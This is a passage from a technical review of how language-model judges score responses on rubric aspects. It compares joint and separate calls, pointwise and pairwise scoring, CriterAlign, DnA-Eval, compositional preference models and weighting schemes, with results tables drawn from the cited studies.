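A comparison with human labels is therefore more useful for choosing a mode. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in both modes. The judges assessed 1,021 submissions on about five criteria each, including chemistry answers, learners' essays, chatbot replies and whole dialogues. The researchers took the submissions from seven benchmarks and divided them into nine test sets. All judges read the same criteria, and accuracy was the share of verdicts that matched the human label.

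There are 27 combinations of judge and test set. The two modes differed clearly in accuracy in four of them, came out within 5 points of each other in 16, and gave inconclusive results in seven. Two of the clear differences favoured one joint call and two favoured separate calls. The table shows how many verdicts changed and what that did to accuracy:

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between modes | Verdicts that differ when a joint call is repeated | Accuracy of joint calls minus separate calls | The same without the learners' essays |
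|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 points | −0.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 points | +1.2 points |

Switching modes changed more verdicts than repeating the same request did, so the other criteria on the list also affect these judges' verdicts. But the switch corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong, except on the learners' essays, where joint calls raised the accuracy of Luna and Gemini by about 6 points. Both had graded the essays much more harshly than the human raters did, and were somewhat less harsh when they saw all the criteria together. None of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from zero.

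Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests as joint calls but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. Luna cost $1.84 for all nine sets with separate calls and $1.01 with joint ones. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the smaller difference in cost mainly to the text a judge writes about every criterion in either mode.

For short lists, the choice of mode seems to matter little for average accuracy. However, the joint runs took place eight days after the others, and the model names didn't specify a version, so an update could have affected the comparison. The study also doesn't settle the question for lists of 20 or 30 aspects, where the rest of the list may have a larger effect, or for preference pairs, since the judges graded single submissions. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that read images as well as text, does cover pairs. Joint calls affected its judges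 unevenly. According to the paper, a judge that writes all its verdicts in one pass is more likely to favour the same response on every criterion. This would be a serious fault in a split judgment, because the aspects would no longer provide separate evidence.

### Different judges, same errors

Rao and Callison-Burch mainly study a cheaper way to score aspects. A decision model reads a submission with all its criteria and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. They tested two such models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on the same nine sets.

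Jev judged everything for about 6 cents. With separate calls, the three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Even so, Jev was significantly less accurate than a language model in only four of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another four. Decider was significantly less accurate in five and significantly more accurate in eight.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges that work so differently also make different mistakes, which would let one catch the other's errors. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts on these cases, or 96%, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

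The researchers also simulated a judge that keeps the decision model's confident verdicts and passes the rest to a language model. This saved money, but it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points when the language model was in the same price class as the three above. That figure is optimistic, because they chose the confidence threshold on the same cases they used to measure the gain.

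Some of the shared errors may come from the labels. On most sets, the human raters followed each benchmark's instructions, while the models were given shorter criteria written for the study. If the raters followed a convention that the criteria left out, all the models could make the same errors. Using separate calls, more reasoning or more expensive models didn't remove the shared errors. A developer who scores aspects with several models therefore can't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

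### Pointwise or pairwise scoring

Pointwise scoring works well for conditions that a response either meets or fails, such as a word limit, but it can hide differences. If two programs both draw a readable chart, each gets a yes for readability even if one chart is much easier to read. A pairwise judge can pick the better chart, but its choice may depend on which program it reads first.

A developer can also turn pairwise verdicts into a score for each response. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, do this for moral dilemmas, films, wines and chatbot responses. A model proposes 10 to 15 aspects for each domain, such as emotional depth for films, and then compares sampled pairs of options on one aspect at a time. For aspect $k$, the method finds the scores $s_k$ that best explain the verdicts:

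$$\min_{s_k} \sum_{(i,j)} -\log \sigma\left((2y_{ij} - 1)(s_k(i) - s_k(j))\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if option $i$ has more of the quality, 0 if option $j$ does, and ½ if the difference is negligible. This is the formula for training a reward model, applied to one aspect instead of a whole preference. In the formula as printed, the bracket is always zero when $y_{ij} = ½$, so a tie adds the same amount whatever the scores are and, oddly, does nothing to bring the two options' scores closer together.

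Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried a simpler version, in which the model gives each option a value directly, but they report in a footnote that pairwise judging consistently produced better ratings. Pairwise judging also takes only one comparison per aspect when there are two responses. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with more options (eight options make 28 pairs), so the method compares only a sample.

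### CriterAlign compares responses aspect by aspect

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed test of the two kinds of scoring. Its judge predicts which of two programs people prefer. The judge was developed on BigCodeReward, a collection of human choices between programs, such as web pages or small games, written for the same instruction. It reads the code with any output and screenshots, then answers A, B or tie. Because ties are possible, accuracy on this benchmark isn't comparable with accuracy on pairs where one response always wins.

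CriterAlign judges a pair as follows:

1. A model reads the instruction and both programs and writes 16 to 20 aspects on which they might differ.
2. The judge compares the programs on every aspect in a single call. Each verdict is A, B, tie or insufficient evidence.
3. If an aspect ends in a tie, a model proposes up to two narrower ones. CriterAlign drops proposals that repeat or contradict others, and the judge compares the programs on the rest.
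4. The judge repeats all the comparisons with the programs in the opposite order. CriterAlign discards every verdict that changes.
5. The judge reads the programs again, together with the remaining verdicts, and decides on A, B or tie. No weighted sum is involved, so one serious fault can count for more than several small advantages.

CriterAlign splits an aspect when the two programs tie. RRD has a similar step, but it splits an aspect when too many sample responses satisfy it.

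Steps 1, 2 and 5 also use written guidance, which a model prepares in advance from about a fifth of the data without any change to the judge's weights. For each of these examples, a holistic judge makes a choice and explains it. Another model is given people's votes, both overall and on five aspects such as correctness and interface design, and suggests reasons for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads these records and describes where the judge's reasons tend to differ from people's. It writes general guidance and separate guidance for six kinds of task, including games and diagrams.

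CriterAlign therefore combines the two approaches to timing. It generates an aspect list online for each pair, but it learns about human preferences in an offline stage that runs once.

### A swap test on three aspects

The swap test in step 4 needs a rule for comparing verdicts from the two orders, because the labels A and B refer to positions. If $v_i^{\rightarrow}$ is the verdict on aspect $i$ in the original order and $v_i^{\leftarrow}$ the verdict in the swapped order, CriterAlign keeps the verdict only if

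$$v_i^{\rightarrow} = \pi(v_i^{\leftarrow}), \qquad \pi(A) = B, \quad \pi(B) = A$$

Ties and verdicts of insufficient evidence stay as they are under $\pi$.

The question about warfarin and ibuprofen from the previous section can serve as an invented example. Response A recommends ibuprofen and says when to see a doctor about the knee. Response B warns about bleeding. Suppose the judge compares them on three aspects:

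| Aspect | Original order | Swapped order, as written | Swapped order, mapped back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding | B | A | B | Keep |
| Says when to see a doctor | A | B | A | Keep |
| Is easy to follow | A | A | B | Discard |

On the third aspect, the judge chose whichever response came first, so the test cancels A's win on it. A's lead of two aspects to one becomes a tie at one each, and the final decision depends on whether the warning matters more than the advice about the knee.

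The test only detects verdicts that depend on order, so it would miss the error if the judge overlooked the bleeding risk in both orders. SC²'s comparator has a similar limit, since it checks whether a table contradicts itself but not whether it is true.

On BigCodeReward, a program's position strongly affected verdicts on single aspects. Before the test removed the verdicts that depended on position, 44.4% favoured the first program and 31.5% the second, although people chose the two about equally often. Afterwards the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. The test is designed to produce this near balance, so it isn't evidence of better judgment. Li and colleagues state that the test removed 25,464 verdicts, about a third, but their totals before and after differ by only 19,666, or 26%. The test removed at least one verdict in 92.9% of the examples.

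### Which parts of CriterAlign help

Li and colleagues tested CriterAlign on 3,785 pairs that played no part in writing the guidance, using Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that reads images as well as text. As a holistic judge, this model reached 60.4%. Every pointwise method they tried with it did worse. LLM Rubrics, which simply generates a list and scores both programs on it, reached 50.3%, Chasing the Tail 53.3% and RRD 55.0%. The next table starts from RRD and adds the parts of CriterAlign one by one:

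| Version | Accuracy (%) | Compared with the holistic judge |
|---|---|---|
| RRD with pointwise scoring | 55.0 | −5.4 |
| RRD with pairwise scoring | 61.8 | +1.4 |
| With splitting of tied aspects | 62.2 | +1.8 |
| With general guidance | 63.6 | +3.2 |
| With the swap test | 64.6 | +4.2 |
| With guidance for each kind of task | 66.3 | +5.9 |

Switching from pointwise to pairwise scoring brought the largest gain, 6.8 points. The pairwise version of RRD also has a model decide the verdict, whereas the pointwise version adds up weighted scores. That difference doesn't explain the gain, because having a model decide from pointwise results gave at most 53.3% accuracy, 8.5 points below the pairwise version.

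Splitting tied aspects added only 0.4 points, or about 15 of the 3,785 pairs, which could easily be chance. The swap test added 1 point, or about 38 pairs, but required repeating every comparison.

The guidance doesn't need an aspect list, so Li and colleagues also gave it to the holistic judge. They then tested the same guidance on WebDevJudge, a set of human choices between web pages. The table gives accuracy in percent:

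| Judge | BigCodeReward, no guidance | BigCodeReward, with guidance | WebDevJudge, no guidance | WebDevJudge, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 60.4 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| CriterAlign | 62.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

On BigCodeReward, guidance raised the holistic judge's score by 4 points, while CriterAlign's aspects added about 2 points with or without guidance. Most of the combined 5.9-point improvement therefore comes from learning what these raters care about, which a developer can do without using aspects. On WebDevJudge, where the guidance came from other people's choices, aspects alone added 3 points, and guidance raised CriterAlign's score by only another 0.7.

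Other judges improved too. With guidance they wrote themselves, Gemma-4-31B rose from 57.7% to 64.5%, and Kimi-VL-A3B, a weaker model, rose from 46.5% to 56.9%. With guidance from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-VL-A3B reached 60.7%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-32B as a holistic judge.

CriterAlign makes roughly eight calls for each pair, while the holistic judge makes one. The experiments don't include a holistic judge that has the same guidance and takes a vote over eight calls, four in each order, so it's unclear whether the last 2 points come from the aspects or the extra calls. CriterAlign also judges about 20 aspects in a single call. The prompt tells the model not to let one verdict affect another, but the experiments don't test whether this works by judging each aspect in a separate call.

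In one published case, a plausible set of verdicts misses the most important difference between two responses. The instruction asks for a C++ program that displays Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. The holistic judge prefers program A for its simplicity, and CriterAlign prefers program B. B gets credit on all five aspects printed with the case: colour, visual appeal, stable output, adjustable settings and consistent treatment of cells near the edges. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither program really has adjustable settings. As printed, program A has the wrong result for three of the eight possible combinations of cells, so it draws a single diagonal line, while program B implements the rule correctly. None of the five aspects covers whether the program computes Rule 30.

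## Combining aspect scores into one preference

The choice of rule for combining aspect scores matters when each response scores higher on at least one aspect. If one response scores higher on every aspect, almost any rule will pick it.

In an invented example, a judge gives response A 9 out of 10 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and gives response B 6 and 9. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1 - w$ on harmlessness, the totals are

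$$S(A) = 9w + 4(1 - w) = 4 + 5w, \qquad S(B) = 6w + 9(1 - w) = 9 - 3w$$

A wins only if $w$ is greater than 5/8, or 0.625. With equal weights, B wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

The threshold depends on the gaps between the scores. A leads by 3 points on helpfulness and B leads by 5 on harmlessness, so the threshold is 5 / (3 + 5) = 0.625. If the judge had scored harmlessness 6 and 7 instead of 4 and 9, B would still lead on it, but A would win at any helpfulness weight above 0.25. Aspects with widely spread scores therefore have more influence, even if all the weights are equal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the same problem in judges that score a list of criteria. A judge may correctly score good responses above bad ones on every criterion, but by different amounts, so equally weighted criteria contribute unequally to the total.

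### Double counting and minimum scores

Suppose a developer adds "detail" to the list, and the judge gives A 9 and B 6. If A's detail is what made it helpful, the new aspect repeats the helpfulness score. The same two responses can now win or lose depending on the list and the rule:

| List and rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aspects, equal weights | 6.5 | 7.5 | B |
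| Three aspects, equal weights | 7.3 | 7.0 | A |
| Three aspects, one vote each | 2 votes | 1 vote | A |
| Three aspects, minimum of 5 on harmlessness | Excluded | 7.0 | B |

Helpfulness and its near copy have about 67% of the total weight, which is above the 62.5% threshold. RRD's weights for correlated aspects would lower that share to about 59% and make B win again. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which minor aspects produce the wrong winner instead. A response that names the wrong capital of France beats the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

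A minimum harmlessness score excludes A whatever the weights, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for the harm. This suits aspects that work as constraints, as Bai and colleagues observed of harmlessness. But it makes the verdict depend heavily on one score. If the judge gave A 5 for harmlessness instead of 4, A would be eligible and win by 23 points to 21 when all three aspects are added up. The developer also has to decide what happens when both responses fall below the minimum.

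*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a related rule in training a model to give medical advice. The researchers sorted criteria into groups and counted a group only if the response met every criterion in it, so easy advice could no longer make up for a missed emergency referral in the same group. When they trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary weighted sum, its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered a third of the loss. Training probably makes the weighted sum's fault worse than it would be in a single comparison, because it rewards the model for every easy point it can find.

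### DnA-Eval calculates the sum outside the model

If nobody has set the weights, a model can propose them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DnA-Eval*, combined proposed weights with a calculation that the model didn't perform itself. The name stands for decomposition and aggregation. DnA-Eval judges a pair as follows:

1. If the human raters worked with a set of aspects, the judge uses that list. Otherwise, a model writes three questions from the prompt alone.
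2. The model reads both responses and scores them on one aspect. It does this in a separate call for each aspect.
3. The model reads the prompt and the aspects, but not the responses, and proposes a percentage weight for each aspect.
4. A program multiplies the scores by the weights and adds them up. The response with the higher total wins, and equal totals are a tie.

In a published example, the user asks the model to speak as Sheldon, a character from a television comedy, and to give his opinion of hand dryers. The user also forbids openings such as "As Sheldon". Response 2 begins with exactly those words. When GPT-4 scored the responses directly, it gave Response 1 an 8 and Response 2 a 9. With DnA-Eval, it produced these scores:

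| Aspect | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 7 | 8 |
| Helpfulness | 20% | 8 | 7 |
| Relevance | 25% | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail | 10% | 7 | 8 |
| Creativity | 15% | 7 | 8 |
| Depth | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 8.05 | 7.80 |

The result here depends on the weights. Without them, both responses total 47 points and tie. If each aspect gets one vote instead, Response 2 wins three to two.

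### Results on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested four judges, all now superseded, on four benchmarks. FairEval has 80 questions and four predefined aspects. They also took 400 pairs from MT-Bench, which has six predefined aspects. The other two benchmarks were 319 LLMBar pairs designed to mislead judges and InstruSum, which covers 100 articles and summaries of them written to meet specific requirements. These two had no predefined aspects, so the judges wrote their own.

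The table shows percent agreement with the human labels, including on pairs that people labelled as ties. Every benchmark except LLMBar has such pairs. In the last column, the model received the aspect scores and wrote the overall scores itself.

| Benchmark and judge | Direct scores | Explanation, then scores | DnA-Eval | Model combines aspect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairEval, GPT-3.5 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 56.3 | 51.3 |
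| FairEval, GPT-4 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| FairEval, Llama 2 13B | 46.3 | 43.8 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| FairEval, Mistral 7B | 52.5 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 50.0 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| MT-Bench, Llama 2 13B | 53.8 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 55.0 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | 53.8 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 53.3 |
| LLMBar, GPT-3.5 | 29.8 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 30.4 |
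| LLMBar, GPT-4 | 70.8 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 75.5 |
| LLMBar, Llama 2 13B | 29.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 33.9 |
| LLMBar, Mistral 7B | 32.9 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 27.6 |
| InstruSum, GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 23.0 | 60.0 | 43.0 |
| InstruSum, GPT-4 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| InstruSum, Llama 2 13B | 53.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| InstruSum, Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 |

DnA-Eval did better than direct scoring in 13 of the 16 cases, tied in two and lost in one, with an average gain of 4.6 points. With Mistral, however, it did worse on three benchmarks than asking for an explanation before the scores.

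Aspect scoring did worse than direct scoring only with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, where agreement with human judgments fell from 67.8% to 65.3%. With ties excluded, agreement rose from 74.4% to 78.4%, so the loss came from the tied pairs. Weighted totals from six aspects are rarely equal, while direct scores easily can be. Li and colleagues argue that GPT-4 had detected slight but real differences in pairs that people considered equal. A developer who wants ties could treat narrow leads as ties.

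The improvement of up to 39.6% claimed in the paper's abstract is a relative figure for GPT-4 on FairEval without ties, where agreement rose 16.7 points, from 42.4% to 59.1%. These percentages match 28 and 39 correct answers on 66 pairs, so the difference is 11 pairs. With ties included, the gain was 5 points, or four of the 80 questions.

Because the benchmarks are small, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more random seeds, but they used the same questions. They found a significant improvement in 13 of the 16 cases. DnA-Eval needed 5,375 model calls, compared with 899 for direct scoring, and with GPT-4 it cost $51.36 instead of $14.77.

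The average gain was 1.5 points on the two benchmarks with predefined aspects and 7.7 points on the two with generated aspects. This difference can't establish that generated lists are better, because Li and colleagues never tried both kinds on the same pairs, and the benchmarks differed in their tasks and room for improvement. The direct-scoring prompts came from the original benchmarks, and MT-Bench's standard prompt already names its six aspects.

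### What the calculation and the weights contributed

When the models combined the aspect scores themselves, agreement was on average 5 points lower than with the calculated sum and slightly lower than with direct scoring. Li and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at this kind of arithmetic. For these judges as a group, aspect scores were useful only when combined in a suitable way.

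GPT-4's average fell by only 1.2 points when it combined the scores itself, compared with 6.3 points for the other three judges. Newer models may have even less trouble. The model combining the scores was also not told to apply the proposed weights, so the comparison changes the weighting as well as the arithmetic. A sum with equal weights would have separated the two effects, but the experiment doesn't include one.

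The proposed weights varied sensibly between tasks, at least with GPT-4, the best judge. It gave creativity an average weight of 19.9% for writing and 6.4% for maths, while its weight for accuracy rose from 17.7% to 29.4%. According to the paper, all four models gave accuracy more weight in maths than in writing, but its table shows Llama 2's weight for accuracy falling from 22.3% to 20.6%. Llama 2's average weights for role play also add up to about 144%, though the excess doesn't affect the verdict because both responses get the same weights.

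Li and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to weight the aspects and compared their rankings with the models'. On MT-Bench and LLMBar, the models' rankings differed more from people's than two people's rankings differed from each other. On InstruSum, the reverse was true for three of the four models. A model's weights may therefore look sensible but reflect priorities that the human raters don't share.

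### Compositional preference models learn the weights

With enough labelled pairs, a developer can estimate the weights from people's choices. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) did this with 13 aspects, called features. A language model rated each response from 1 to 10 on one feature at a time, without seeing the other response. The researchers added response length as a fourteenth feature and rescaled every feature to the same average and spread, which removes the problem of unequal score ranges.

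They then fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two responses' scores:

$$P(y_1 > y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_{c} \lambda_c \left(r_c(x, y_1) - r_c(x, y_2)\right)\right)}$$

Here $r_c$ is the rescaled score on feature $c$, and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. This is the usual formula for a reward model, except that the single score is a weighted sum of the scores on named features. Only the 14 weights come from the preference data.

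In one published example, two responses answer the question "What things can I create with java programming?" The first explains that Java is a language for creating applications, and the second is just "Robots". The paper gives five of the feature scores for this pair. The first response scores higher by 0.70 on helpfulness, 0.99 on detail, 2.26 on factual accuracy and 2.36 on attention to context, and the two tie on readability. Multiplied by their fitted weights, these differences add up to 0.93, which gives the first response a 72% chance of being preferred.

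Go and colleagues used 20,000 pairs each from Bai and colleagues' data and the Reddit collection SHP. They fitted the weights once with ratings from GPT-3.5 and once with ratings from Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model. The table gives the weights for Bai and colleagues' data. A higher score is meant to be better on every feature, so a positive weight for "not biased" means that people tended to prefer the less biased response when the other features were equal.

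| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readable | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
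| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Understands the intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent between the two models, apart from a few features, but those exceptions are large. Readability has a positive weight with one model and a negative weight with the other, and helpfulness drops from first place to ninth. The rank correlation between the two sets of weights is only about 0.27.

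These differences can arise even if people wanted the same thing in both cases, because many of the features overlap. The regression can put the weight on "helpful" in one case and on "considers the context" in the other. Each fitted weight measures what a feature adds once the others are in the sum, and it also depends on how the model rates that feature, so reading the weights as a list of what people value is risky.

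The weights also can't correct bad ratings. In another published pair, a response claims that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted the Mona Lisa, and GPT-3.5 rated its factual accuracy above average.

### Stability and best-of-n selection

Go and colleagues tested how much their models depend on the particular pairs in the training data. They fitted two models, each to a separate sample of 10,000 pairs. A small language model then wrote up to 256 responses to each prompt, and the researchers picked the one that the first fitted model scored highest, a procedure called best-of-n selection. It tends to favour responses that the scoring model overrates, so it exposes errors that a random sample might not reveal.

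As the number of candidates grew, the two standard reward models' scores for the selected response moved further apart, while the two compositional models' scores stayed close. Samples of more than 500 pairs were enough for stable scores. Some of this stability arises because both compositional models use the same feature ratings and differ only in 14 weights, so they also repeat any error in the ratings.

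In a further test, the researchers treated an established reward model's scores as the truth and trained new models on its choices. They then checked whether selecting candidates by a new model's score also raised the established model's score. As the number of candidates grew, the rank correlation between the two average scores was 0.93 on both datasets for the compositional model with Flan-T5-XL. For the standard reward model, it was 0.67 on Bai and colleagues' data and 0.06 on SHP. The compositional model with GPT-3.5 reached 0.98 or higher, but cost limited that test to at most 16 candidates, and selecting from fewer candidates gives less opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

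They also compared the best of 16 responses with a random one from the same 16. Claude 2, not a person, decided which was better. The table shows how often the selected response won, in percent:

| Model that selected the response | Bai and colleagues' data | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, with GPT-3.5 | 81.0 | 67.2 |
| Compositional, with Flan-T5-XL | 74.2 | 58.0 |
| Standard reward model, same data | 58.8 | 56.4 |
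| Established reward model, more data | 82.9 | 61.9 |

The clearest comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same data and the same underlying model. The compositional model led by 15.4 points on Bai and colleagues' data, but by only 1.6 points on SHP, well within the margin of error. Claude's instructions may also have helped the compositional model, because the four qualities Claude had to rate (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail) all have counterparts among the 13 features.

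Most of the 15.4 points didn't require splitting the judgment. The compositional model won 70.7% of the time with helpfulness as its only feature, and the other 13 features added 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3 points on each figure. The six most important features did slightly better than all 14, at 75.4%. Go and colleagues suggest that the standard model had too little data, while the prompted model could draw on what it had already learned. The established reward model's 82.9% fits this explanation.

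Learned weights also apply only to preferences like those in the training pairs. Go and colleagues describe their pairs as choices based on helpfulness, and harmlessness isn't among their features, so their model has no weight for settling a conflict like the one between A and B. Collecting new labels takes time, so developers may want to simulate them. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) uses labels from language models playing different personas to learn how to combine several judges' scores. Weights learned from such labels reflect the simulated raters' preferences.

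### Different weights on the same verdicts

Comparing DnA-Eval with compositional models wouldn't show which weights are better, since the two also differ in their aspects, ratings and data. Yang and colleagues isolated the weights by keeping the criteria and the yes-or-no verdicts the same. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the verdicts, and GPT-4.1 set the weights where a method needed a model to do so. The table gives accuracy in percent, with half credit for ties:

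| Weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Bench, chat | Difficult chat | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 72.0 |
| Numbers proposed by the model | 77.8 | 58.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 72.3 |
| Importance labels from the model | 78.2 | 60.4 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| RRD's correlation-based weights | 78.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
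| Pairwise comparisons of importance | 79.5 | 61.2 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 81.8 | 76.2 |

Numeric weights assigned by the model, the approach closest to DnA-Eval's, improved on equal weights by only 0.2 points on average and did worse on two benchmarks. Coarse labels such as "essential" and "optional" gained 1.5 points. A model may be able to tell which criteria are essential but not whether one deserves a weight of 20% or 25%.

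The last row is Yang and colleagues' own method. A model compares two criteria at a time and decides which is more important for the prompt, once in each order. The entry $a_{ij}$ in a table $M$ is a fixed ratio $\alpha$ if criterion $i$ wins both times, $1/\alpha$ if criterion $j$ does, and 1 otherwise. The weights are the solution of

$$M w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. The ratio between any two weights equals the corresponding entry only if the entries fit together, meaning that $a_{ij} a_{jk} = a_{ik}$ for every three criteria. If the model ranks three criteria in decreasing importance, the entries don't quite fit. The first criterion would need $\alpha^2$ times the weight of the third, but the entry for that pair is only $\alpha$. The weights still follow the ranking in this case. If the comparisons form a circle instead, no weights can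 agree with all of them. When the entries fit too badly, the model repeats all the comparisons with its earlier reasons in view.

In the example with A and B, suppose the model rates helpfulness and harmlessness as equally important and detail as less important than either, with $\alpha = 2$. The weights are then 40%, 40% and 20%, and B wins 7.2 to 7.0. But this doesn't always prevent double counting. The model can also rate two criteria as equal because they overlap, and if it rates all three as equal, A wins again.

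Weights from pairwise comparisons scored 2.6 points higher than equal weights on average. When the model compared all the pairs in one call, the gain shrank to 0.9 points. The 2.6-point gain is somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the limit for badly fitting entries separately for each benchmark. The method needs 90 calls for a list of ten criteria, and 90 more if the model repeats the comparisons, but a developer can reuse the weights for every response to the same prompt.

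A second controlled test, in *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found even smaller differences. It combined the same verdicts in four ways: with importance scores from 1 to 5, with RRD's weights, and with each of these when the criteria were arranged in a tree. Accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 73.2% with one judge and between 71.3% and 73.3% with the other. RRD's weights lowered accuracy by 1 point for one judge and raised it by 0.3 points for the other.

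Neither test includes weights learned from human choices. *JudgeProfile* offers some indirect evidence about them. It describes each judge's priorities with one set of weights, then changes the weights to bring the judge closer to human preferences. For three of four judges, this worked less well than further training on all the data. The paper suggests that a judge may weigh attributes differently for different queries, or that the attributes may interact, which a single set of weights can't capture. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) reports that scores from language models tend to bunch together, which makes it harder for a regression to find good weights.

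Even with well-chosen weights, a doubtful verdict counts as much as a certain one. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) criticises equal weights for this reason. A simple remedy would be to replace each yes or no with the judge's probability that the answer is yes. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, this changes little when the judge is confident, because its probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

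### Letting the judge weigh the evidence

A model that makes the final decision doesn't have to follow a fixed formula. It can treat harmlessness as decisive for a request about explosives and irrelevant for a poem, or notice that two aspects describe the same strength. CriterAlign relies on this flexibility when its judge rereads both programs before the verdict. With DnA-Eval's older judges, letting the model combine the scores lowered agreement, but the drop was small for GPT-4, which suggests that a capable model can combine scores about as well as a sum does.

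Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In one, GPT-4o-mini checked each criterion separately, and the reward was a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding known pitfalls. In the other, the judge read the whole list with its importance labels and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score produced the best results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed sums "can be brittle". In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scoring the whole list at once also did better, recovering nearly 40% of the lost quality, compared with a third when the criteria were grouped.

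Both results concern the trained models, and in both the judge made an overall judgment without giving separate verdicts. So they favour a holistic judgment with a good list over a sum, but they don't test whether a model combines separate verdicts well. Gunjal and colleagues also measured judges' accuracy directly on pairs of medical answers. Judges of every size were more accurate with the list than without it, and the smaller ones gained most. But the rejected answers were deliberately altered copies of the approved ones, so the pairs may be easier to tell apart than two independent responses.

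A weighted sum also makes stored results easier to reuse. If a hospital decides that harmlessness should count for more, a developer can change one weight and recalculate every past verdict from the saved scores. If a model made each decision instead, the developer has to change the model's instructions and judge all the pairs again.

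## When splitting the judgment lowers accuracy

Adding aspects has made several judges worse. GPT-3.5 lost about 4 points on the harmless set when Yan and colleagues added an aspect list to its plain prompt, and every pointwise method in the CriterAlign experiments did worse than the holistic judge.

Splitting the judgment can lower accuracy for several reasons. The list may omit the quality that decides the comparison or include a requirement that doesn't suit the prompt. The judge may misapply a good aspect, for example by choosing the response it prefers overall when asked which is more concise. Or the judge may assess each part correctly but still reach the wrong overall judgment, for example because it checks each statement in a response but overlooks what the response leaves out, or because it counts the same quality more than once.

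### Lists that make the judge worse

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without generated lists on RewardBench 2, excluding its ties questions. Each judge with a list wrote it from the prompt alone, then used it as guidance to pick the best of four responses. Because the judge makes a single choice, the experiment tests the list more than it tests splitting the judgment. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the averages weight the five categories equally.

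| Judge | Average, no list | Average, own list | Safety, no list | Safety, own list | Precise instructions, no list | Precise instructions, own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 46.1 | 71.3 | 33.6 | 26.7 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 50.6 | 69.6 | 41.1 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
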